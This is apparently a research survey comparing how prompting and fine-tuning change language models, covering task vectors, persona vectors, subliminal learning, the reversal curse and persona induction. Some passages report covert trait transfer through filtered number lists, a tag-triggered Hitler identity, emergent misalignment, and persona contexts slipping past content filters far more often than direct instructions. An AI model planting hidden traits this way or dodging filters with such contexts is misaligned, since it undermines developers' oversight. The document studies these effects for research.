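In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, direct access to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 494 million parameters. Each frontier model received 16 examples of a task, such as turning verbs into the past tense or adding 7 to a number, and had to change the weights so that the small model could do the task without examples. Each could run the small model at most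 50 times and couldn't use gradients.

In 89 of 138 runs, the editors' main strategy was to measure a task vector and write it into the weights, although nobody had told them about task vectors. They probably knew the idea from published research, since they used its established name in 95 runs. The simplest version of the edit uses a single unit of a feedforward network, with a key k that determines when the unit is active and a value v that it adds to the residual stream. The editor chooses k so that the unit responds to the format of the test prompt, and sets v to the task vector. For an activation x, the unit adds about v when k · x is 1 and about (k · x)²v, which is close to zero, when k · x is near 0.

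| Method | Average accuracy on six tasks | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in context | 89.3% | none |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 494 million |
| LoRA adapter trained on the examples | 87.9% | 22 million |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 8,512 |
| Task vector written in by a fixed script | 59.2% | 2,688 |

(The Fable figure covers the 16 of 18 runs that it finished. The script's figure also covers completed runs only.)

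Skianis and Likas compared the shift that each weight change causes in the residual stream with the shift that the examples cause. After the last layer, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.72 to 0.82 for the models trained with gradients, including the distilled ones, and 0.67 to 0.87 for the edited models. The trained models matched the prompted model's output on 81 to 83 percent of test questions. When the prompted model was wrong, they made the same mistake 13 to 18 percent of the time.

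These similarities are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and Skianis and Likas conclude only that such an update "ends where ICL [in-context learning] ends". A fixed matrix turns the last activation into next-token probabilities, so two models that give the same answer need final activations that agree in the directions that matter for that answer, whatever happened in earlier layers.

An edit's similarity to in-context learning does not always predict its accuracy. The script that simply writes in the task vector produced the updates most similar to in-context learning, yet it scored close to zero on both arithmetic tasks. Two arithmetic edits to Llama-3.2-1B reached 100 percent, compared with 83.4 and 80.6 percent for in-context learning. The cosines between their shifts and those from the examples were 0.01 and 0.00, so these edits did the same task by a different computation.

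When the task vector didn't work for a past-tense edit, Fable found another wording of the question that the small model already answered correctly. Fable then changed the weights so that the model would treat the test format like that wording. Although this edit took a different route from the prompt, the model's activations came close to the prompted ones in the upper layers.

Rewording the test in a question-and-answer format that the editor had not seen reduced the accuracy of Fable's edits to 13 percent, while in-context learning stayed at 89 percent. A rank-1 weight change trained with gradients got 48 percent. The key in a typical edit detects the prompt format and responds only a little more strongly to its own task than to the other five, so a new format can switch the edit off. In another condition, Skianis and Likas showed an editor four wordings and told it that all of them would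 count. Average accuracy on those four rose from 32 to 78 percent, but it was only 20.9 percent on five other wordings. On those five, the fine-tuned models scored between 17.1 and 29.8 percent. The prompted model scored 79.9 percent, but it had an advantage because its examples also used the new wording.

The results of Mishra and colleagues and those of Skianis and Likas can both hold, despite their apparent conflict, because they measured different things. Mishra and colleagues looked at attention outputs, where a context enters the computation. A gap is expected there because a prompted model can attend to the examples, while a fine-tuned model has none in its context. Skianis and Likas looked at the accumulated result in the residual stream, and the figures of 0.72 to 0.82 come from after the last layer. Mishra and colleagues also found better agreement near the end of the network than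 in the middle.

The two studies also used different tasks. A single vector can encode "give the antonym" fairly completely, but it may not capture a set of worked math solutions. The kind of training target can't explain the whole difference in results, because most of Skianis and Likas's gradient-trained models learned from correct answers, as Mishra and colleagues' models did. Together, the studies suggest that prompted and trained models often reach similar final states through middle layers that work differently.

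### Directions that track character

For character, the best-known evidence of a link between prompts and training comes from *Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers instruct a model to show the trait in some answers and to avoid it in others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives the formula for a trait t:

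v_t = (average activation over answers with the trait) − (average activation over answers without it)

The direction comes entirely from prompted behavior. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models and measured how far the training had moved their activations along it. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found a strong correlation between that shift and how much the trained model showed the trait. The training data did not have to mention the trait. For example, fine-tuning on math problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined toward evil. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that such directions could be used to control these personality shifts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it involves changing the activations and observing the result.

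*Where is the Mind?* proposes that persona vectors are "gateway features". On this hypothesis, a network already contains many ways of responding, and a shift along a persona direction makes a set of them available. Fine-tuning can produce such a shift by effectively adding a constant vector to the residual stream, which takes less change than learning each new behavior separately. The directions seem to predate assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and found that they still steered the finished assistant.

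Such a correlation can hold even if prompting and fine-tuning change the activations in largely different ways. For example, if each fine-tuning run shifts the activations by a vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with the persona vector, the distance moved along the persona vector could still predict the trait perfectly across runs. But that direction would account for only 9 percent of each shift's squared length, and the other 91 percent could be unlike any change the prompt causes.

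A prompt's own effect is also more than the fixed shift in one direction that a persona vector captures. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with two different prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". They looked for a transformation that would turn the activations under the first prompt into those under the second. Adding one fixed vector, and then also allowing rotation and uniform scaling, explained much of the change. To test whether this mattered for behavior, they replaced an activation under the first prompt with its transformed version and let the model continue. These simple transformations made the output more like that under the second prompt. But the activations came close to the arrangement that the second prompt's task calls for only when they allowed a general linear transformation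 plus a shift, which can mix dimensions freely.

Fine-tuning also has general side effects that can distort comparisons. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned 24 copies of a Qwen model, each on a different trait, and measured how training shifted their activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, even for traits expected to be opposites. A direction common to all the runs made up about half the length of each shift. After the researchers removed it, the pairs of supposedly opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs. A positive cosine between two fine-tuned models can therefore reflect only that both were fine-tuned, so comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one requires a control model fine-tuned on neutral data.

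In newer models, Hunter and colleagues compared the behavioral side effects of prompting and training by increasing one trait at a time and measuring what happened to the other 23. The side effects of a system prompt had a rank correlation of 0.58 with those of fine-tuning the same model for the same trait. The average side effects of fine-tuning for other traits predicted them equally well, and the side effects of fine-tuning a different model for the same trait predicted them better (0.71). Hunter and colleagues think the persona selection model, in which both prompts and training select a character, is right in its general direction, but that it doesn't explain why the method used to bring out a trait affects the side effects so systematically.

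### How far each method moves a model

Another way to compare prompting and fine-tuning is by the size of their effects on a model's representations. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six versions of each of three language models, each an "expert" in a domain such as spatial, numerical or social thinking. They made one set with system prompts and another with LoRA adapters trained on text from each domain. Fine-tuning moved the six experts' representations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

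The ratio is hard to interpret as evidence about mechanism. It compares the experts within each set of six rather than each prompted expert with its fine-tuned counterpart. The interventions also differed in content, since each system prompt named a domain and asked the model to focus on it, while each adapter learned from a collection of domain text. Even if both had shifted the model in the same direction, the adapter might have shifted it further.

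The main purpose of the experiment was to predict brain activity in people listening to stories or reading, and those results also suggest a difference in kind. Overall, prompted and fine-tuned experts predicted activity in the brain regions for their own domains about equally well. But in the two narrative datasets, the prompted spatial expert matched its region, while the fine-tuned one was at chance. Fine-tuning worked better for the numerical expert. The spatial difference did not appear in any of the behavioral tests.

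Sourati and colleagues measured distance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations by measuring whether inputs that are similar to each other in one set are also similar in the other. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change the score, because every input keeps the same neighbors. However, the next layer of the original network couldn't use the rotated activations.

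In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), adding a random rotation to a fitted mapping from one model's activations to another's left the CKA score unchanged, but made the mapping worse than always guessing the average activation. The paper also used a test that changed activations in one model and checked for the corresponding effect in the other. This test accepted the real mapping in all four setups and rejected every false one. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA and related measures compare what a simple linear readout could extract from two networks, and were not designed to show that the networks share a mechanism.

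A low similarity score does not prove that the mechanisms differ, either. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that networks often perform a task equally well with quite different representations. Some of these differences may only be changes of coordinates that leave the computation the same.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning provides a more direct test, because it involves a prompt, a training run and interventions on both. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

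1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. A student with the same original weights trains on the remaining answers, without the cat prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats far more often than before.

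This is off-policy context distillation on inputs unrelated to the prompt. It works for only some animals, but when it does, the student can't have copied the preference from examples of it.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d, and the matrix J describes how small weight changes affect the model's outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. One gradient step to reduce the student's squared error changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this change with d is a multiple of ‖Jd‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or at least not away from it. This holds whatever the task is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the step could move it away from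 the teacher.

The derivation applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas a prompted teacher has the original weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the link in the activations. They defined one vector for the prompt and one for the training, each as an average over number tasks x:

v_teacher = average of [ h₀(trait prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x) ]

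v_student = average of [ h_θ(neutral prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here h₀ is the original model's activation and h_θ is the trained student's. The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training. In a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine stayed at about 0.1.

When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations but left the cat prompt in place, students trained on the teacher's numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added v_teacher instead, students did acquire it. In a trained student, they replaced the component along v_student with the original model's value, which eliminated more than half of the preference. Adding v_student to the original model produced the preference without any training.

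For this simple trait, the prompt and the training work largely through similar directions, and those directions affect behavior. Of the measurements described here, this is the best evidence for a shared mechanism. But Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything, since removing it left some of the preference in Qwen, their main model. System prompts whose effect a single vector could not reproduce, including those for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, did not transfer through numbers at all. In ordinary context distillation, the training text shows the desired behavior openly, so the part of a prompt's effect that a single vector doesn't capture can transfer too, perhaps by other means.

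The trained preference also depends on the prompt, even though it is stored in the weights. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favorite animals. Without any system prompt, it did so in 12.9 percent, not much above the original 8.9 percent. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little.

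The adapter seems to have turned the word "Qwen" into a signal that later attention layers use. The signal did not work when the researchers inserted it at the last token before the answer, where attention could no longer carry it to another position. In this respect the student resembles a prompted model, in which attention also picks up an instruction from earlier in the context. But the trigger, "Qwen", was a cue that happened to be present in training, and a model given the cat or wolf prompt would not need it.

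Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with adapters. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred a preference by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The teacher models in that study got their preferences from fine-tuning, not from a prompt.

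Tang and colleagues also weakened the claim that transfer requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, though it is much stronger when they do. When both started from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up with a higher probability of naming the teacher's animal than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent of students still beat every control, but typically by less than one point. Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears, since random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's reproduced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another model family.

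### Removing a direction from activations or from training

An intervention can show that a direction matters for a behavior, but different computations can feed into the same direction. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Removing one direction from the fine-tuned model's activations at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent, but removing the same direction from the adapter's weight update cut them only to 13 percent.

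The researchers found a similar contrast for a small set of persona directions. The misalignment vanished when they removed these directions from the activations, but not when they removed them from the gradient during training. The behavior therefore depended on activity in those directions, but training did not have to write to them directly. Presumably it changed other weights that affected the same directions later in the network. A prompt and a training run could likewise activate the same persona direction in different ways.

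To compare routes, researchers have to examine the components that produce the direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces which attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, contribute to the misalignment direction in separately fine-tuned models. It found three locations that the models share, where one model's activations could partly replace another's. Swapping activations between a prompted model and its distilled copy would test the shared-mechanism hypothesis more directly than any similarity score, especially in the middle layers, where Mishra and colleagues found the largest differences.

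## Giving the same material in context or through fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare prompting and training without looking inside the network. They give a model the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, then ask questions that the information answers only indirectly. If both methods produced the same computation, the model would draw the same conclusions either way. It often doesn't with newly invented facts. With characters, the conclusions match more closely, but still only partly.

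### Facts learned in one direction

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using invented facts that it couldn't have seen in earlier training. One dataset is about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who is described in training as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gives the description, and the model has to choose between Daphne Barrington and three other names. For a second group of celebrities, the training set included sentences with the name first and sentences with the description first, so the model had practice in completing a description with a name.

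With the whole dataset in its context, the model chose correctly almost every time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, a failure known as the reversal curse. It scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training, and the correct name never had. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

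A fair test must only require conclusions that follow from the material given. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "dogs are mammals" implies that mammals include dogs, but not that mammals are dogs.

Other datasets used made-up words. For example, the model was given the statement that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Giving the data in context still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make a long context harder to use, since the in-context score on the celebrity test also fell when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Model size also matters, as a smaller version of Gemini did worse on some logical inferences with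 the data in context than after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, replaced its words with invented ones and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on the articles, the model beat chance on reversed facts. It may have relied on other facts instead of reversing the ones it was trained on. For example, if the training text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings are evidence that eagles are birds. The model still did better with articles in its context than after fine-tuning. Neither method worked well for categories when the articles gave only their parent category.

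Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap on the celebrity test by adding inferences to the fine-tuning data. A language model read the documents and wrote these inferences, which included rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that combined several documents. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the celebrity test as the model with the dataset in context, and it did better on parts of the hierarchy. The weights could therefore store the reversed facts, though fine-tuning on the documents alone had not put them there.

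### Attempts to repair the failure

Several researchers have since tried to fix the problem without training the model on the reversed facts used in the test. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) changed the training objective. In masked language modeling, a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, not only the text before them. In masked fine-tuning, an ordinary language model reads a sentence with words missing and learns to predict the complete sentence. The training sets also contained many other facts in both directions, to teach the model that such facts are reversible.

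| Dataset | Masked language modeling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, answer never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(Percentages of reversed questions answered correctly. Ordinary training scored near zero.)

In the last column, the researchers never hid the name that answers the reversed question, so the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence. The models learned to reverse a fact only when they were trained to predict in that direction. The networks' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models stored two separate entries, though their test could have missed a more complicated link.

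Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 100 invented couples, such as that Alice's husband is Bob. They added statements that contain no new information, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. With these additions, accuracy at naming each husband's wife rose from about zero to about 50 percent. It was close to 100 percent when each name was a single token and about 10 percent when each name had three tokens.

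A proof for a one-layer transformer explains how such statements can help. In a simplified version with one couple, the weights form a matrix whose columns stand for the name in the question (Alice, then Bob) and whose rows stand for the name in the answer. The fact about Alice's husband requires a 1 at the lower left. In this model, gradient descent favors the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is low for simple patterns. With the forward fact alone, that matrix is

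[[0, 0], [1, 0]]

and a question about Bob gives no support to Alice. The identity statements require a 1 in both diagonal positions, which leaves one free entry:

[[1, x], [1, 1]]

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Training therefore fills in the link from Bob to Alice, although no example required it. In the full version, the word for the relation then determines whether the answer is Alice or Bob.

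The proof assumes that "husband" and "wife" already have exactly opposite representations. In the real model, the simpler statement that the name of Alice is Alice did not work. The wording that did work nearly states the answer, since "Alice's husband" also refers to Bob.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason before answering, rather than changing the facts it was trained on. They fine-tuned it on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On syllogisms, which combine two facts, the model did about as well as it did with the dataset in context. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts on which the model had not practiced reasoning. Adding written-out inferences about the first set to the training data gave no measurable benefit on the second. Reasoning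 lets the model put facts it can recall in the forward direction into its context by writing them down.

Pure reversals, for which no chain of other facts leads to the answer, stayed well below the in-context level. The model could only guess and check. When asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through celebrities one by one, recalling each description and comparing it with the question. This works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls its description correctly. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts. Its training had included practice at producing every name, so a bias toward familiar endings can't fully explain the failure.

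### Consequences the student never sees

The reversal failure matters for distillation because the student learns only from the teacher's responses to the sampled inputs. It may not learn a consequence of the prompt that none of those responses reflect.

Suppose a shop's system prompt says that customers' privacy matters more than convenience. The developer samples 1,000 requests, all for another customer's address, and the teacher declines every one. The same value implies that the assistant should keep addresses out of a public error log when it writes code for the shop. The prompted teacher can work this out because the value is in its context as it writes the code.

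Now imagine two students that both decline the 1,000 requests exactly as the teacher does. One keeps addresses out of the log and the other doesn't. The distillation loss is zero for both, so nothing in it favors the first student. If the developer adds 50 coding requests, the loss can tell them apart. Say that the teacher leaves the addresses out 95 percent of the time and the careless student 10 percent. Treating this as a simple choice between two options, the divergence on each coding request is

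0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 1.99

The average over all 1,050 requests is then about 0.095 for the careless student, and training has a reason to correct it.

How the model generalizes determines which student the first dataset would produce. A common value such as privacy may be easier to generalize than an invented fact, because a pretrained model already connects privacy with addresses, logs and many other things. Those connections may help, much as the larger hierarchy helped Gemini with reversals. A rule specific to one company has fewer such connections. A familiar idea is not always enough, however. Dhoot and colleagues' largest Gemma student learned to be cautious but refused good gambles that its teacher accepted.

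The remedy that worked for Lampinen and colleagues is close to context distillation, since they fine-tuned the model on inferences that a model had written with the documents in its context. Distillation can therefore transfer a prompt's consequences if someone gets the teacher to express them, but one can hardly list every consequence of a broad value in advance.

### A new identity from harmless facts

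Fine-tuning a model on a person's interviews can make it better at imitating how the person talks than putting interview material in its context, but also more likely to contradict what the person said. *InterviewSim* (2026) had Qwen3-8B imitate 100 people based on their interviews. With 100 questions and answers in its context, the model had a contradiction rate of 13.8 percent. Separate LoRA adapters, each trained on about 1,375 questions and answers from one person, raised the score for similarity of personality from 74.8 to 77.8 percent. The contradiction rate also rose, to 16.6 percent, even though the adapters had trained on far more of the interviews.

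Facts about a person can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning on harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler made models answer unrelated questions as Hitler might. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) put such details in the context instead. Each was a short exchange about a topic such as his birthplace, daily habits or favorite music, and none identified him on its own.

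After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to biographical questions. A judge model scored its answers to five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, from 0 to 100 for alignment. The average fell from about 92 to 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, many of which have little to do with Hitler's views, the average fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also identified itself as Hitler, but its alignment scores fell less than Llama's.

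In a follow-up with nine characters and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models crossed the halfway point after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless characters caused almost no misalignment even when models adopted them fully, while harmful ones led models to voice the character's views on unrelated questions up to 80 percent of the time. So the drop in alignment came from who the character was, not from the mere act of reading biographical facts. Content filters flagged 3 percent of these contexts, compared with 24 to 33 percent of direct instructions to play the same characters.

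The two methods did not always have the same effect. Fine-tuning on datasets about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names also produces broad changes in behavior, but Berczi and colleagues saw essentially no change with up to 90 examples from these datasets in context. They suggest that in-context examples produce broad changes only when the model can settle on a coherent character that is well represented in its original training data. This can't fully explain the difference, because fine-tuning on the same datasets still changes behavior broadly.

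### A formula for the switch

The sudden change of identity fits the belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues, in which examples and activation steering both add to the log odds of a persona. In full, the formula is

log odds of the character = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any evidence, m is the strength of steering, and a is its effect per unit. N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of their evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The logistic function turns the log odds into a probability.

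To see how this produces a switch after about six facts, take b = −5, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, with no steering. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The log odds are then −5 + 2√N. The probability of the character is 0.7 percent with no facts, 5 percent after one, 27 percent after four, 73 percent after nine and 95 percent after sixteen. The halfway point comes where the log odds are zero:

N* = (−(b + am)/γ)^(1/(1−α)) = (5/2)² = 6.25

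Each fact adds a modest amount of evidence, but the behavior changes quickly around the crossover point. Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the formula's crossover points and those in Llama-3.1-8B's answers at different steering strengths. The formula also worked for a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the tone of financial news.

Berczi and colleagues propose adding fine-tuning as another term:

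log odds = starting value + change from fine-tuning + change from context

A fine-tuned model's behavior can always be written this way, since any probability between 0 and 1 has log odds. The proposal becomes testable when it predicts how context and fine-tuning combine. In the example, fine-tuning that adds 3 to the log odds should raise the probability with no facts to 12 percent and lower the halfway point from 6.25 facts to one. Berczi and colleagues have fitted the curve for context but left a joint fit of context and fine-tuning for later work.

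They tested whether context could undo fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then gave it sample exchanges in which an assistant says, for example, that as an AI it has no physical form. After two passes through the training data, the samples recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment, but after five they recovered only 14 percent. This fits the idea that more training moves the starting odds further, so it takes more context to reverse the shift.

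Some results don't fit a single sum. In lightly trained models, the first four to eight of these samples made the Hitler identity more likely, although their content was evidence against it. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format initially triggered what the model had learned in training. They also trained a model to adopt the identity only when special tags surrounded a question. Samples with the tags lowered its rate of claiming the identity from 60 percent to zero, but samples without them raised it to 72 percent. The formula needs separate odds for each cue to describe this.

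These results support a limited shared mechanism. A prompt and a training run may both make a model more likely to act as a character it already knows. But some datasets produce broad changes only through fine-tuning, not when the same examples are given in context. The easy transfer of a familiar persona is therefore weak evidence that values or facts not tied to such a persona would transfer too.

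### The same character by different routes

A model can claim the same identity but behave differently depending on how it was given that identity. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 act as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. Each time, it introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the model with biographical examples in its context refused. The model fine-tuned to be Voldemort recommended finding compromising secrets, and the model with a two-sentence system prompt recommended turning the public against the journalists.

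The system prompt matched or exceeded plain fine-tuning on every measure of how firmly GPT-4.1 held the identity. On harmful requests, the system prompt's results were closer to those of fine-tuning than to those of the in-context examples, so the split was not simply between context and weights. The contents also weren't matched, because the system prompt named the character and the examples only implied it. A reader of the post doubted that prompting could instill a persona as deeply as training, since Maiya and colleagues had found prompted personas much easier to dislodge. The reader also wondered whether larger models just follow system prompts better. The model family clearly matters, since the same kind of system prompt scored 0.96 with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.35 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model adopts a persona.

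Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether a model that speaks as a historical figure also comes to treat the figure's beliefs as true. They used false statements that the figure would have accepted, such as Charles Darwin's presumed belief in an aether that carries light. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored each statement on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

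System prompts, biographical facts in context and ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers all changed what Llama 3.3 70B said but had little effect on the probe's truth scores. Fine-tuning raised the scores for outdated beliefs by 0.05. Character training by Maiya and colleagues' method, which distills a constitution and then adds the model's own writing about itself, raised them by 0.12. The two models differed more in behavior. When researchers inserted an outdated claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the fine-tuned model defended the claim 14 percent of the time and the character-trained model 62 percent. The character-trained model also relied on such claims in later reasoning in 70 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for the fine-tuned model.

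Both trained models had the persona's system prompt in context during these tests, so neither figure measures training alone. Ordinary fine-tuning and character training both changed the weights, but by these measures the effect of ordinary fine-tuning was closer to that of a prompt than to that of character training.

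## Combining a prompt with training

Most of the evidence so far compares a prompted model with a trained one. Researchers have also combined prompting with training, either by putting a distilled prompt back into the student's context or by fine-tuning a model with a prompt in place and then removing the prompt.

### Putting a distilled prompt back

One might expect that restoring a prompt would not affect a student that has fully absorbed it. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this property context invariance and tests it after on-policy distillation in 14 configurations, each a combination of models and a task. Eight used system prompts for answering medical questions or recognizing harmful text, four used grid games with strategy tips in the prompt, and two used math problems with general advice on solving them. In 8 of the 14 configurations, restoring the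 prompt lowered accuracy and made the student fail questions it had answered correctly without the prompt.

The usual training objective leaves this case unconstrained. Let q_x be the student's distribution over answers to a request x without the prompt, q_xc its distribution with the prompt c, and T_c the prompted teacher's distribution. On-policy distillation minimizes the average of

KL(q_x ‖ T_c)

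and q_xc does not appear in it. The same weights produce both distributions, so training on one also changes the other, in ways that the loss never checks.

One remedy is to add a second term, KL(q_xc ‖ T_c), so that the student must also match the teacher when it has the prompt. If both terms reach zero, the student's distributions with and without the prompt are equal, but real training stops short of zero, and the two can still differ considerably. Suppose the teacher splits its answers evenly between two good options, while the student chooses the first option 90 percent of the time without the prompt and 10 percent of the time with it. Each of the student's distributions has a KL divergence of 0.37 from the teacher's, but their divergence from each other is 1.76. When Wang and colleagues tried this remedy on medical questions, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66 percent after ten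 training steps, then gradually recovered.

Their own method, no-context anchoring, compares the student's two distributions directly:

L = KL(q_x ‖ T_c) + β KL(q_x ‖ q_xc)

In the second term, training holds q_x fixed and adjusts only the prompted output to match it. The weight β was 0.5 in most configurations. By Pinsker's inequality, restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer by at most the square root of half the second divergence. A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the change to 10 percentage points.

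The penalty reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 configurations. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points, and about two-thirds of it came from three of the game configurations.

| Task and student | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, prompt restored | Overturned | Anchored, prompt restored | Anchored, overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% | 75.3% | 1.6% |
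| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% | 22.1% | 50.5% | 8.1% |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 75.8% | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 19.7% |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B with a 4B teacher | 10.9% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% | 70.1% | 13.3% |
| Math, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 61.7% | 61.6% | 15.9% | 62.0% | 14.3% |

(Percentages of correct answers or games won. "Overturned" is the share of successes without the prompt that became failures with it.)

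Some of these successes might have become failures anyway. The tests on games and math problems used random sampling, so a model could solve a problem once and fail the next time on identical input. In the last row, restoring the prompt barely changed accuracy, so it fixed about as many answers as it broke. The tests with system prompts had no random sampling, but in two of those configurations accuracy dropped by only about one point on roughly 500 questions. Each configuration also had only one training run.

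The larger drops are harder to dismiss, and they don't all have the same explanation. In Sokoban, the student had surpassed its prompted teacher, and restoring the prompt lowered its score to roughly the teacher's level. In FrozenLake, the distilled Qwen3-4B scored 23 points lower than the original model when both had the prompt, so training had damaged its ability to use the tips.

### Different machinery or an untrained input

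These failures do not show that prompting and training work through different mechanisms. The student's system prompt was always empty during distillation, so the student was never trained to answer with the prompt in place. A model can easily fail when a prompt is combined with distilled weights if it wasn't trained on that combination, even if the two share a mechanism.

A shared mechanism might even imply that restoring the prompt changes behavior. In the earlier example, a safety prompt raises a model's refusal rate from 20 to 90 percent, which adds about 3.58 to the log odds of refusing. If distillation adds the same amount to the same internal quantity, and the two effects add up, the distilled model would refuse 99.7 percent of the time with the prompt restored. Bhargava and colleagues found that restoring the prompt often strengthened the distilled effect. Context invariance would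 require the shared quantity to stop rising once either the prompt or the training had raised it.

The anchoring penalty's success supports the explanation that the model had simply not been trained on this input. Anchoring took the same number of training steps as ordinary distillation, with only one extra pass through the model per step, and the weight changes had nearly the same rank structure. But the penalty's gradients pointed in directions largely unrelated to those of the distillation loss, so ordinary distillation would not have provided much of this training.

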